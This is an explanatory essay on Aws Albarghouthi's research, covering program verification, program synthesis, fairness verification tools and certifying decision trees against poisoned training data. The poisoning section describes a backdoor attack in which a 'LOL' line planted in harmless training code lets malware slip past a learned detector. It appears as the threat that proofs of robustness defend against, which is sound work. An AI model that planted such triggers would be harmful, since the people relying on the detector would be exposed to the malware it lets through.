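# Aws Albarghouthi: from program verification to trustworthy machine learning

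## Who is Aws Albarghouthi, and what did he do before he turned to machine learning?

Aws Albarghouthi (the first name rhymes with "house") is a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He works on program verification, which means proving mathematically, and usually automatically, that a program satisfies a stated property on every allowed input. His early research was on ordinary software such as device drivers. Around 2016, he and his colleagues began applying the same methods to programs learned from data, asking, for instance, whether one can prove that such a program treats groups of people alike. This move is interesting because a proof needs a specification, a precise statement of the property the program should satisfy. Engineers can often write one for a device driver, but it is much less clear what the specification should be for a decision about a loan or a job.

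### Education and first post

Albarghouthi studied software engineering at McMaster University in Ontario from 2004 to 2008, then earned a master's degree and a doctorate at the University of Toronto, both under Marsha Chechik. The doctorate ended in 2014 according to Albarghouthi's CV (2025), but the thesis is dated 2015.

His master's thesis, *Abstract Analysis via Symbolic Executions* (2010), is about concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once and share variables. Its running example is two processes that must never both be in a protected section of code. His method runs the program on symbols instead of numbers and stops a run when it reaches a state that matches an earlier one on a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether x ≤ y. Every error it finds is real, because it follows only steps the program can take. If a further check shows that the explored states represent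 all the others, the program is safe.

During his doctorate he interned at Microsoft Research three times: in Bangalore in 2011 with Aditya Nori and Sriram Rajamani, in Redmond in 2012 with Kenneth McMillan, and in Cambridge, England, in 2013 with Byron Cook and Josh Berdine. He told a programming-languages blog that he was, as far as he knew, "the first to complete the coveted MSR hat trick", a remark repeated in UW-Madison's *Albarghouthi joins computer sciences' renowned programming languages group*. His thesis is based on a technique that McMillan had introduced, and Nori later co-wrote FairSquare, the 2017 fairness verifier. In the thesis acknowledgements, he lists Loris D'Antoni, who later worked with him on fairness, among the friends he made on his travels as a graduate student.

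In the same acknowledgements, Albarghouthi writes that the Canadian research council's committee refused him a postdoctoral fellowship and ranked his application in the bottom eight percent, and that he got a faculty position instead. He started at Madison as an assistant professor in January 2015.

### Why a loop needs an invariant

Testing a program means running it on some inputs and checking what happens. If the program contains a loop that can repeat any number of times, it has infinitely many possible paths, and no finite set of tests can cover them all. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops, and the same is true of most other questions worth asking about programs. So any automatic verifier must fail on some programs, by running forever or by giving up. In his doctoral thesis, *Software Verification with Program-Graph Interpolation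 and Abstraction* (2015), Albarghouthi aimed for algorithms that "answer some questions about programs most of the time".

The questions he took on concern safety properties. A safety property picks out a set of bad states that the program must never enter. Here is about the smallest program that shows the problem:

```
x = 0; y = 0
while (*) { x = x + 1; y = y + 1 }
assert x == y
```

The star means the loop may stop after any number of rounds. The last line is an assertion, a claim by the programmer about the values at that point. The bad states are those in which the program reaches that line with x and y different. A test of five rounds confirms that x and y both equal 5, but it doesn't show whether they would still be equal after a sixth.

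A proof has to cover all the rounds at once, using an invariant, a fact that holds each time the program reaches a given point, such as the start of the loop. Here the invariant can be "x = y". It holds at the beginning because both variables are 0. If it holds before a round, it holds afterward, because adding 1 to equal numbers leaves them equal. It also rules out a failed assertion. These three checks are short enough for a machine to do without help, using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula, including arithmetic, can be made true. For the second check, the solver looks for a state where x = y holds before a round but not after it, and finds none.

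Checking an invariant is thus the easy part. The thesis is about finding one.

### Interpolants

McMillan's method, which he published for hardware in 2003 and for software in 2006, starts from a single path. Take the path that goes round the loop once and then fails the assertion. Write its steps as a formula A, and the failure as a formula B:

A: x₀ = 0, y₀ = 0, x₁ = x₀ + 1, y₁ = y₀ + 1

B: x₁ ≠ y₁

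A and B contradict each other, so the program cannot take this path. An interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only the variables that A and B share, here x₁ and y₁. A solver can extract one from its proof of the contradiction. The verifier then tests it as a possible invariant for every path.

Many formulas qualify, and they are not equally useful. "x = 1 and y = 1" follows from A and contradicts B, so it is an interpolant, but it proves only that this one path is harmless, because one more round takes both variables to 2 and the formula no longer holds. "x = y" is an interpolant for the same path, and it still holds after every round. A verifier that gets "x = y" is finished after one path, while one that gets "x = 1 and y = 1" has to move on to the path with two rounds, where it may get "x = 2 and y = 2", and it can continue this way indefinitely. According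 to Albarghouthi, the method works in practice because a solver's proof tends to use mainly the facts that matter for the contradiction, so the formulas it yields are often simple and general. He called interpolation "unguided" because nothing guarantees this.

The toy program is too small to show a second difficulty. Each if-statement doubles the number of paths through a program, so twenty in a row give more than a million, even without loops. McMillan's software method examined paths one at a time and relied on heuristics to keep the number down. The thesis's first contribution was to examine them together. Albarghouthi and Arie Gurfinkel, his main collaborator on the doctoral work, represented the paths as a directed acyclic graph (a network of steps with no way back to an earlier one) and encoded the whole graph as one formula. One call to the solver then either finds a real path to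 the error or produces interpolants for every point in the graph, which they named DAG interpolants. They computed these by putting the graph's points in a line and applying existing techniques for straight sequences of instructions.

### Abstract interpretation, and the tool UFO

The older way to find an invariant is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It runs a program on a simple description of a whole set of inputs, such as an interval, so that the result covers every input in the set. On the toy program with intervals, x and y both begin in [0, 0]. After one round they may be 0 or 1, so the interval grows to [0, 1], then to [0, 2], and would keep growing forever. The analysis therefore replaces the growing upper bound with infinity, a step called widening. Another round changes nothing, and the analysis stops with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

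Both facts are true and quick to compute, but they don't help prove the assertion. Intervals describe each variable separately, so they allow x = 3 with y = 5, and the verifier raises a false alarm. A richer kind of description that can relate two variables would include x = y, but it takes more computation, and somebody has to choose it beforehand.

Abstract interpretation moves directly toward an invariant but may be unable to express the one it needs, while interpolation can express anything the logic allows but may not converge. Albarghouthi's thesis combines them in a loop. The verifier first runs abstract interpretation. If the result excludes the error, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier collects the paths that seem to lead to the error and gives them to the solver as one formula. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, the program has a real bug and the programmer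 gets the path that leads to it. If it finds none, the alarm was false, and the verifier uses DAG interpolants to tighten the description before resuming the analysis. On the toy program, intervals supply x ≥ 0 and an interpolant can supply the missing x = y.

The appendix of the thesis has a slightly longer program that needs both x ≥ 0 and x = y. After the first loop, a second loop subtracts 1 from each variable while x > 0, and the program then signals an error if y is not 0. Knowing only that x ≥ 0 tells us nothing about y. If we also know that x = y, then both variables must be 0 when the second loop ends, so no execution can reach the error.

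Albarghouthi, Gurfinkel, Chechik and their colleagues built these algorithms into UFO, a tool for C programs that uses the LLVM compiler framework. Using a compiler saved work but also caused a problem. In C, a variable that the programmer never initialised has no defined value, and the compiler may assume whatever makes the program simplest. Albarghouthi gives the example of a program that calls one function if an uninitialised variable x equals 0 and another if it does not. LLVM treated both conditions as false and reduced the program to nothing, so a verifier would have proved an empty program safe. Because a proof holds for the program that the tool analyses, under the meaning that the tool assigns to it, the team had to add a step that gives each variable an explicit unknown value before the compiler simplifies the code.

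### The 2013 competition

Each year the International Competition on Software Verification runs automatic verifiers on a common collection of programs. *Second Competition on Software Verification* (Beyer, 2013) describes that year's rules. Eleven tools competed on 2,315 C programs, with fifteen minutes of processor time for each program. For nearly all of the programs, a tool had to decide whether any execution could reach a line labeled ERROR. It earned 2 points for correctly declaring a program safe and 1 for finding a real bug, and lost 4 for a false alarm and 8 for a missed bug. A tool that declared every program safe would have gained 3,610 points on the 1,805 correct programs and lost 4,080 on the 510 faulty ones.

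UFO, which Gurfinkel, Albarghouthi, Sagar Chaki, Yi Li and Chechik entered together, took four gold medals and one bronze.

| Category | Programs | Solved by UFO | Points (maximum) | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlFlowInteger | 94 | 94 | 146 (146) | gold |
| DeviceDrivers64 (Linux drivers) | 1,237 | 1,228 | 2,408 (2,419) | gold |
| ProductLines | 597 | 597 | 929 (929) | gold |
| SystemC | 62 | 51 | 65 (87) | gold |
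| Loops | 79 | 64 | 54 (122) | bronze |

It was quick as well. In ControlFlowInteger it needed 450 seconds of processor time in total, against 1,200 for the runner-up.

SV-COMP's *Results of the Competition* (2013) lists the same tool with a score of −208 in the Overall category, although Beyer reports that it had solved more programs than any other entrant. Teams could opt out of a category's ranking, and UFO's team opted out of four, including concurrency and memory safety, which require reasoning about threads and data structures that UFO did not support. The organisers still ran UFO on those programs for the Overall score, and they weighted every category equally, however few programs it held. Under their formula, the categories UFO did enter come to roughly 1,700 points, so it must have lost about 1,900 through wrong answers in the other four.

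Albarghouthi wrote that UFO won every category for which he and his colleagues had designed it, which is fair if one leaves out Loops, where it raised ten false alarms, and FeatureChecks, where it won no medal. No single kind of abstract description did best on all the programs, so the team ran seven versions of UFO side by side and cut some of them off after 10, 20 or 60 seconds. All seven used DAG interpolants to deal with false alarms, so the medals are decent evidence for that idea, though they don't separate its effect from that of the other methods UFO used. A year later a similar version won two silver medals. Rival tools had improved, and new programs in the collection used arrays, which UFO could not model precisely.

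### Writing programs instead of checking them

When he arrived at UW-Madison, Albarghouthi told the university that tools for proving programs correct could also make programming "a much easier, more automated task". He meant program synthesis, in which a computer generates a program from a specification or from examples of its behaviour. He had already worked on this as a student. *Recursive Program Synthesis* (Albarghouthi, Gulwani and Kincaid, 2013) presented Escher, an algorithm that builds recursive programs, which call themselves on smaller inputs. The user supplies pairs of inputs and outputs. To describe the length of a list, for example, the user could start with three pairs that map an empty list to 0, a one-item list to 1 and a two-item list to 2. Escher then searches for a recursive program that fits the pairs, building it from a set of basic instructions. That set is not fixed,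 so the same search can work on numbers, lists or trees.

At Madison he took this further with his student Calvin Smith. In *MapReduce Program Synthesis*, Smith and Albarghouthi (2016) asked whether someone who cannot program could get a program that processes gigabytes of data by giving one small example. MapReduce is a programming style, popularized by Google, for spreading work over many machines. A "map" step applies the same function to every item in parallel, and a "reduce" step combines the results two at a time.

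Their tool starts from templates with holes, such as "map with some function, then reduce with some function", and searches for functions to fill them. The templates keep the search manageable and guarantee that the resulting program can run in parallel. To get a word counter, the user supplies two tiny documents, "hello pldi" and "hello popl", and the desired counts (hello 2, popl 1, pldi 1). The tool produces a program that splits each document into words, turns each word into a pair such as (hello, 1), and adds up the numbers for each word with the function c1 + c2.

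The slightly simpler function c1 + 1 fits the example equally well. The word "hello" occurs twice, so the reduce step gets the values 1 and 1, and 1 + 1 is 2. But if "hello" occurs four times, different machines may combine the values in pairs. Each pair gives 2, and c1 + 1 then turns 2 and 2 into 3, which is wrong. Another grouping would give a different count. Nobody controls the order in which results arrive on a cluster, so the reduce function must give the same answer for every order and every grouping, which means it must be commutative and associative. Joining pieces of text is not commutative, since "ab" is not "ba". Averaging two numbers is not associative, since 0, 1, 3 and 4 give 2 if the machines first average 0 with 1 and 3 with 4, but 1.375 if they average 3 with 4, then bring in 0, then 1.

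Smith and Albarghouthi therefore had the tool use an SMT solver to prove both properties before accepting a reduce function. It rejects c1 + 1 and keeps c1 + c2. This is verification again, used here as part of a search. The proof is needed because the user's example covers only one input and can't guarantee that the function gives the same result for every order in which the network might deliver the data.

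They tried the tool on tasks including ones that used data from Twitter, Wikipedia and cycling records, and reported that it efficiently found correct programs that scale to large data from a small number of examples. The proof establishes only that the answer does not depend on the order of the data. Whether the program computes what the user intended still depends on the examples, and partly on the building blocks the user gives the tool. In another demonstration, the tool sorts web pages into three groups by number of views, with boundaries at 100 and 10,000, but it can do so only if somebody has included suitable constants among those building blocks.

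In his first years at Madison, he also worked well outside his own field, with Bilge Mutlu on programming robots that interact with people, with Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau on storage systems, and with Paraschos Koutris on databases.

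## How did he turn fairness into something a program can be proved to have?

In 2016 Albarghouthi began working on fairness with Loris D'Antoni, a fellow professor at Madison who became his most frequent co-author, the graduate student Samuel Drews, and Aditya Nori of Microsoft Research. That May the news organisation ProPublica had published an investigation of software that courts, including some in Wisconsin, use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Its reporters found racial bias, a finding the software's maker disputes. Most computer scientists working on the problem were looking for ways to train fairer models. In *Fairification*, a post on his blog, Albarghouthi (2017) saw a "silver lining" in automated decisions because one can reason rigorously about a program, debug it and fix it.

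### People as random inputs

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, treated fairness as one more property to verify. Their program makes a decision, such as whether to hire someone, and its inputs are people. A list of allowed inputs is not enough here, because a rule that treats one pool of applicants evenly may treat another pool unevenly. So they described the population with a probabilistic program, a program whose inputs or steps are random, so that its properties are statements about probabilities. Each run produces one imaginary applicant. Here is their example, slightly reworded:

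```
population:
  ethnicity = normal(mean 0, deviation 10)
  rank      = normal(mean 25, deviation 10)
  years     = normal(mean 10, deviation 5)
  if ethnicity > 10: rank = rank + 5

decision:
  hire if rank <= 5 or years - rank > -5
```

"Rank" is the ranking of the applicant's college (lower is better), and "years" is years of work experience. An ethnicity value above 10 means the applicant belongs to the minority, which makes up about 16% of this population.

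The property is group fairness, a requirement that compares how often a decision favours members of different groups. The team wrote it as a bound on a ratio:

P(hire | minority) / P(hire | not minority) > 1 − ε

"We've fully formalized fairness, leaving no room for philosophy," Albarghouthi joked on the blog after writing down the formula. With ε = 0.2, the formula expresses a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines, under which the hiring rate for a minority should be at least 80% of the rate for everyone else. For the example above, the team set ε = 0.1, so the ratio must exceed 0.9.

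The decision doesn't use ethnicity, but it fails the test badly. Someone from a college ranked 20th needs more than 15 years of experience, and someone from a college ranked 25th needs more than 20. Minority applicants come from colleges ranked five places lower on average, so they typically need five more years of experience to be hired. Under the normal distribution, the hiring rates are about 9% for minority applicants and 19% for everyone else, a ratio of roughly 0.48.

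### Filling a region with boxes

That calculation is easy only because the example is small. A learned model may combine dozens of conditions, and there is no general method for computing the resulting probabilities exactly. *FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presented a tool of the same name that computes lower and upper bounds on each probability and keeps tightening them.

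The non-minority applicants can be plotted on a chart, with college rank on one axis and years of experience on the other. The applicants the program hires fill a region of this chart, and the hiring rate is the area of that region, with each point weighted by how likely such an applicant is. In general there are more than two random quantities, so the team speaks of a weighted volume. The region here has a slanted edge, where years = rank − 5, and slanted edges make the volume hard to compute. The weighted volume of a box is easy to compute because the random draws are independent, so the probability of landing in the box is the product of the probabilities for its sides.

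The program hires everyone in the box with rank at most 10 and more than 5 years of experience. About 6.7% of non-minority applicants have such a rank and 84% have that much experience, so the box holds 5.6% of them. A second box, with rank between 10 and 15 and more than 10 years of experience, holds another 4.6%, so their hiring rate must be at least 10.2%. Adding more boxes under the slanted edge fits it more closely and raises the lower bound toward the true value of about 18.6%.

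FairSquare uses an SMT solver to find the edges of a box in which every applicant gets the job. The result counts as a proof because it covers all of the infinitely many possible applicants in the box. A preliminary step, called quantifier elimination, rewrites the requirement as ordinary inequalities about the edges. In the example, these require only that the applicant at the worst corner of the box, with the least experience and the lowest-ranked college, still qualifies. After finding each box, FairSquare adds a condition that keeps the next one from overlapping the earlier ones. For an upper bound, it fills the region of rejected applicants in the same way and subtracts the total from 1.

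Without guidance, a solver might endlessly return tiny boxes in places where hardly any applicants fall. FairSquare therefore gives the solver a rough, step-shaped approximation of each bell curve and requires boxes that have a large weight under that approximation. FairSquare also extends each box as far as possible. A poor approximation slows the search but can't produce a wrong answer, because FairSquare computes each box's weight from the real distribution.

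Suppose that after some rounds the minority's hiring rate lies in [0.34, 0.36] and everyone else's in [0.40, 0.42]. The lowest possible ratio is the smallest minority rate divided by the largest rate for everyone else, 0.34/0.42 ≈ 0.81, and the highest is 0.36/0.40 = 0.90. If the required ratio is 0.8, the program is fair and FairSquare can stop without computing either rate exactly. If it is 0.95, the program is unfair. If it is 0.85, FairSquare needs more boxes to narrow the ranges. The team proved that the bounds converge to the exact values, so FairSquare will eventually prove the program fair or unfair, unless the ratio exactly equals the threshold.

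### What FairSquare could settle

The team used a public dataset on American incomes to train eleven models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They imagined an employer using these predictions to set salaries, and asked whether the rate of "high" predictions for women was more than 85% of the rate for men. Four models were decision trees with 4 to 44 conditions, and three were neural networks with one or two hidden units. The other four were linear support vector machines, which add up weighted attributes and compare the sum with a cutoff. The team added two models that they had adjusted in favour of women, and tested all thirteen against three models of the population inferred from the same dataset. The first population model treated all attributes as independent. The second was a Bayesian network, which records how some attributes depend on others, and the third was the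 same network with an extra constraint linking two attributes.

FairSquare had 900 seconds for each of the 39 problems and settled 32.

| Population model | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attributes | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Bayesian network | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Bayesian network with constraint | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The smallest decision tree took under two seconds with independent attributes, and the largest took almost twelve minutes with the constrained network. All seven failures involved the larger support vector machines and the largest neural network, which had just three inputs and two hidden units. When time ran out on that neural network with independent attributes, FairSquare had established only that the ratio lay between 0.03 and 674.7. In three of the failures, it never finished quantifier elimination. Two older tools that also compute exact guarantees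 did worse on these problems, and neither solved any with the constrained network. But one of those tools had been tested on programs with thousands of paths, which FairSquare couldn't handle.

None of the decision trees used a person's sex, but FairSquare proved three of the four original trees unfair once the population model let other attributes vary with sex. As in the hiring example, leaving out the sensitive attribute did not guarantee fairness. One of the adjusted models was a decision tree that changed a "low" prediction for a woman to "high" 15% of the time. FairSquare proved it fair for all three populations, and its accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%.

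### A rival that samples

A much simpler way to estimate a hiring rate is to generate many random applicants, run the program on each and count how many it hires. But a sample can give the wrong rate. Albarghouthi and his colleagues had also pointed out that, for a ratio of two probabilities, nobody can say in advance how large a sample would be enough.

Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019) avoided both difficulties in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*. Their tool, VeriFair, uses a mathematical bound on how far an estimate from a random sample is likely to be from the truth. Ordinary bounds require a sample size fixed beforehand, but theirs remains valid however often the tool checks its results, so VeriFair can keep drawing applicants until the answer is clear. It then uses intervals around the two rates, much as FairSquare does, except that each interval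 has a tiny chance of missing the true rate. They set the overall chance of a wrong verdict at no more than one in ten billion.

VeriFair was faster than FairSquare on 30 of FairSquare's own 39 problems and finished all 39 within 200 seconds each. FairSquare timed out on four problems in this rerun, fewer than in its original test. On the problem with the largest decision tree and the plain Bayesian network, VeriFair took 17.5 seconds and FairSquare took 353. FairSquare was faster mostly on small problems. For a tree with 14 conditions and independent attributes, it took 4 seconds and VeriFair took 120, but translating that problem from Python into C++ cut VeriFair's time to 0.4 seconds.

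The difference in the size of model each tool can handle matters more than the difference in speed. FairSquare analyses a model's internals, so its work can grow exponentially with the model's size, while VeriFair only has to run the model. Bastani and colleagues used VeriFair to check whether a network that recognises sketches of dogs missed those drawn outside the United States much more often than those drawn inside it. A second network generated the sketches. The two networks together have about 16 million parameters, and VeriFair finished in about ten minutes. FairSquare could not analyse this example because the recogniser contains a loop.

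FairSquare's certainty comes with a list of boxes that an outside party can check without trusting the tool. Apart from that advantage, eliminating a one-in-ten-billion risk of error seems to matter little here, since the population model is itself an estimate, and surely a much rougher one.

### Repairing an unfair program

In the FairSquare paper, the team also repaired the hiring example by hand. They multiplied years of experience by five so that it counted far more than college rank, and FairSquare proved that the ratio now exceeded 0.9. But they did not change the cutoff, and for the stated population the new rule hires about 87% of non-minority applicants, compared with 19% under the old one. An employer with a fixed number of jobs could not use the new rule. The ratio does not limit how many people a program hires, so even a program that hires everyone has a perfect ratio.

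An automatic repair should therefore also change as few decisions as possible. In *Repairing Decision-Making Programs Under Uncertainty*, also published in 2017, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews measured the change as the probability that the old and new programs make different decisions about a random applicant. Their example is a program that hires anyone from a top-ten university. They assume that minority applicants attend universities ranked 15th on average and everyone else attends universities ranked 10th on average. Albarghouthi put the ratio of hiring rates at about 0.6, but the distributions he gives yield 0.72, which still fails a requirement of 0.8.

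The user replaces the constants 1 and 10 in the program with blanks, and the tool, DIGITS, searches for numbers to fill them. It draws a few random applicants, say from universities ranked 12th and 17th, and tries each way of dividing them into people to hire and people to reject. For each division, an SMT solver searches for constants that produce it. If the tool then draws someone from the university ranked 15th, it can rule out hiring the other two and rejecting this one, since no single range of ranks does that. DIGITS records such impossible combinations and skips every division that contains them. It checks each candidate program for fairness with a probabilistic verifier and keeps the fair one closest to the original.

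In the example, DIGITS can extend the cutoff from the top 10 universities to the top 15. This raises the ratio to about 0.83 and changes the decision for roughly one applicant in five. The three authors proved that with enough samples, and under some conditions on the program and the requirement, DIGITS very probably finds a repair close to the best one available. Albarghouthi did not claim that this was the best way to remove bias from the program or that the ratio was the right test for bias, since he had chosen both for illustration.

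### A tool for regulators?

In July 2017 the university announced a $1 million National Science Foundation grant for the project, led by Albarghouthi, D'Antoni, Shuchi Chawla and Jerry Zhu. Albarghouthi told Jennifer Smith (2017), in *UW-Madison researchers tackle bias in algorithms*, that he hoped FairSquare would become "a regulatory tool when you're deploying an algorithm making sensitive decisions". Under the scheme outlined in the papers, a government agency would publish a population model, perhaps built from census data, and any organisation that automates important decisions would have to prove its program fair for that population.

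A practical obstacle to using FairSquare is that it needs the program's code, which companies that sell such programs tend to keep secret. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged his sentence partly because the maker of COMPAS, the risk-assessment program used in the state, would not reveal how it weighs different factors. He lost in the state's Supreme Court because the assessment had not been the only basis for the sentence, according to the Associated Press (2017). FairSquare could not have examined COMPAS without the maker's cooperation. VeriFair only needs to run a program, which is less to ask of a company.

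A harder problem is how to define fairness. In the same news report, Albarghouthi said that programs now do sensitive tasks whose correctness is "a debatable ethical, philosophical or moral question". Drews also asked Smith, "Who decides what's fair?" Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, write that there is still no universal definition, and they describe a case in which two common definitions conflict. Six people apply for a loan, three from each of two groups, and the bank approves two from each group, so the approval rates are equal. But the bank refuses one of the four applicants who meet an essential criterion for the loan and approves one who does not meet it. This violates individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people.

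Albarghouthi and his colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote that their aim was "not to add to this debate". Their method takes the definition of fairness as an input and accepts any that can be written as arithmetic on probabilities. A user can compare only qualified applicants, for instance, or limit the ratio from above as well as below. They showed how to write individual fairness in this form too, though it requires reasoning about two runs of the program at once. Their tests covered only group fairness. This is a reasonable answer about the method, but a regulator who wanted to use FairSquare would have to settle the ethical question first, and a company free to pick its own definition could pick one that its program already meets.

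The proof also depends on the population model. As the table above shows, the same decision tree can be fair for one population and unfair for another. The team argued that the usual alternative, checking a program against a fixed dataset, is worse because the dataset may not represent the people the program will be applied to. That is true in principle, but they inferred all three of their population models from the same dataset they had used to train the classifiers, so any gaps in the data could carry over into the proof.

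Albarghouthi later tried an approach that does not need a population model. *Fairness-Aware Programming* (Albarghouthi and Vinitsky, 2019) presented a Python library that lets programmers write fairness requirements into their code. The library then monitors the program's decisions during use, when the people being assessed may differ from those in the training data. This approach provides evidence about real applicants but does not prove that the program is fair before deployment.

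Other researchers have since worked on monitoring too. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, observe that people traditionally evaluate fairness once, on a fixed snapshot of the world, and that the assumptions behind this often fail once a system is in use. They survey methods for monitoring fairness as decisions arrive and for overriding some decisions to keep the results within a target range. A monitor can easily report how the decisions so far have turned out, but it can't reliably forecast the long-run rate without some assumption about how the world may change. A process might refuse everyone for any length of time and then start approving everyone. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues present a tool that monitors and displays the fairness of automated decisions in areas such as lending and criminal justice. An obvious drawback of monitoring,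 which Bastani and colleagues acknowledged when they suggested running VeriFair on real applicants, is that an unfair program may be in use for some time before anyone detects it.

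## What did he and his students prove about learned models and their training data?

FairSquare had timed out on a neural network with two hidden units, so proving anything about the networks people use in practice would take other methods. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) explained the main ones for readers who might know nothing about verification or deep learning. He tried the material on students in CS 839, a Madison course.

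The book's premise is that "neural networks are programs". A network is a graph of simple arithmetic steps. Some steps multiply their inputs by constants and add up the results. Others apply a nonlinear activation function, such as the very popular ReLU, which computes max(0, x) and so turns negative numbers into 0. In one respect such a program is easier to verify than a device driver, because it has no loops, or only loops whose number of rounds depends on the length of the input, so there is no need to search for an invariant.

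Specifying what an image classifier should compute is harder than specifying what a factorial program should compute. Nobody can define mathematically what counts as a picture of a cat, which is why people train networks to recognise cats. Albarghouthi therefore aims for narrower properties than full correctness. The most studied is robustness, which means that a model's prediction stays the same under a defined set of small changes to its input or its training data. For an image, the label might have to stay the same as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than 0.1. There are far too many such images to test them all.

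### Two ways to cover every input

Take a tiny network that computes 2x − 1 and then max(0, ·), and suppose we want to prove that its output y never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The first family of methods in the book, constraint solving, writes the network and the negation of the property as one formula:

```
0 <= x <= 1
v = 2x - 1
(v <= 0 and y = 0) or (v > 0 and y = v)
y > 1
```

An SMT solver finds no values that satisfy all four lines, which proves the property. If we had tried to prove that y never exceeds 0.5, the solver could have returned x = 0.9 as a counterexample, since the output there is 0.8. With enough time, this method always gives a definite answer. But every ReLU adds an "or" to the formula, which can double the number of combinations. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

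The second family is abstract interpretation, which Albarghouthi had used on ordinary programs in his thesis. Here the input is the interval [0, 1]. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives [−1, 1], and applying max(0, ·) to both ends gives [0, 1]. The proof takes two steps, requires no search, and covers infinitely many inputs.

As with ordinary programs, intervals can be far too loose. One example network in the book adds x to −x, so its output is always 0. If x lies in [0, 1], then −x lies in [−1, 0], and adding the intervals gives [−1, 1]. A richer description, the zonotope, records how the two numbers are related. It represents x as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e can be anything from −1 to 1, and −x as −0.5 − 0.5e. The two e terms cancel, so the sum is exactly 0.

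In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2022) proved that this looseness can in principle be made as small as one likes. Any continuous function can be approximated by a network with arbitrarily tight interval bounds, though constructing that network is computationally hard. In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020), Yuhao Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni used abstraction during training to make text classifiers that withstand combinations of changes chosen by the user, such as misspellings and substituted words.

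### When an attacker may have supplied some of the training data

These methods take the trained model as given, but an attacker can also tamper with the training data to change what the model predicts, which is called data poisoning. Albarghouthi describes a network that learns to detect malware from examples of harmful and harmless code. An attacker adds a pointless line that prints "LOL" to some of the harmless examples. The network learns to associate that line with harmless code, so the attacker can get malware past it by including the line.

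In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) worked on proving that poisoning could not have changed a particular prediction. They assumed that an attacker may have added up to n examples to the training set, but that nobody knows which ones. The clean training set is then the present one with between 0 and n examples removed. If training on every such set would lead to the same prediction, the attacker did not change it.

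A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each series ends in a leaf, and the tree predicts the class of most of the training examples in that leaf. Suppose our input reaches a leaf with ten examples, seven white and three black, and n is 2. There is one way to remove nothing, ten ways to remove one example and 45 ways to remove two, so there are 56 possible datasets. The white share is lowest when both removed examples are white, which leaves 5 of 8, and highest when both are black, which leaves 7 of 8. White has the majority in both cases, so these two fractions are enough to show that the prediction is the same for all 56 datasets.

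This shortcut is essential at realistic sizes, because 1,000 training examples and n = 10 give about 10²³ possible datasets. The team's tool, Antidote, represents them all by storing the training examples together with the number that may be missing. It then computes how each step of the learning algorithm affects this pair. This is abstract interpretation again, but here the program under analysis is the learning algorithm and its input is a whole collection of training sets.

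If a count is between 5 and 7 and the total is between 8 and 10, ordinary interval arithmetic gives the fraction a lower bound of 5/10, which no actual dataset reaches. Antidote computes the tight bound of 5/8.

### Why the questions are harder than the leaf

The calculation above assumes that the leaf stays the same, but removing examples can also change the questions in the tree. To choose a question, the learning algorithm scores each candidate by how mixed the classes would be in the two groups it creates, and picks the candidate with the lowest score. If the best two scores are close, removing one example can reverse their order. The input may then reach a leaf with quite different examples.

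Antidote therefore computes a range for each score. Suppose question A scores between 2 and 4, B between 3 and 6, and C between 5 and 7. The lowest score is best, so C can never be chosen, because A always scores lower. B might be chosen for some datasets, so Antidote has to keep both A and B. It does not have to build the whole tree for either, since only the path taken by the input matters.

After that, it has to deal with the different groups of examples that A and B lead to. One option is to merge them into a single description, which is fast but can lose a lot of precision. In an example from the paper, nine training examples have the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, one of them may be missing, and the input is 4. The input stays with the examples from 4 to 10 if the tree tests whether the value is at most 3, and with those from 0 to 4 if it tests whether the value is at most 4.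 Each group has five examples, but the merged description is all nine with up to five missing, which is usually too vague to prove anything. The other option is to keep the cases separate, which is more precise, but the number of cases can grow with every further test.

Numerical data bring another complication, because removing examples can create questions that the original data would never have produced. A tree usually places its cutoff halfway between two neighbouring values in the training data. If the data contain 3, 4 and 7, the possible cutoffs are 3.5 and 5.5, but if the 4 is missing, the only possible cutoff is 5.

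### What Antidote could certify

The team used five datasets and decision trees at most four questions deep. Two of the datasets contain only the ones and sevens from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | What the tree predicts | Training examples | Accuracy with two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | species of flower | 120 | 90.0% |
| Mammographic Masses | whether a tumour is cancerous | 664 | 83.1% |
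| Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer | whether a tumour is cancerous | 456 | 92.0% |
| MNIST, black and white | one or seven | 13,007 | 97.4% |
| MNIST, greyscale | one or seven | 13,007 | 97.6% |

For the digits, they tried to certify the predictions for 100 randomly chosen test images. A certificate is a proof that no change from a defined set can alter a particular prediction. With greyscale images, two questions and up to 64 poisoned examples (about 0.5% of the training data), Antidote certified 38 of the 100. Each proof took about 13 minutes on average and covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible training sets. For one image of a seven, Antidote proved that even 192 poisoned examples could not have changed the prediction.

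On the black-and-white images, with three questions and 64 poisoned examples, Antidote certified 52 of the 100 predictions when it kept the cases separate and 15 when it merged them. Merging reduced the average time from 32 seconds to 0.7 seconds. On the greyscale images, where many more cutoffs are possible, the more precise version, which kept the cases separate, ran out of time on every prediction with three questions, even when only about 0.05% of the data could be poisoned.

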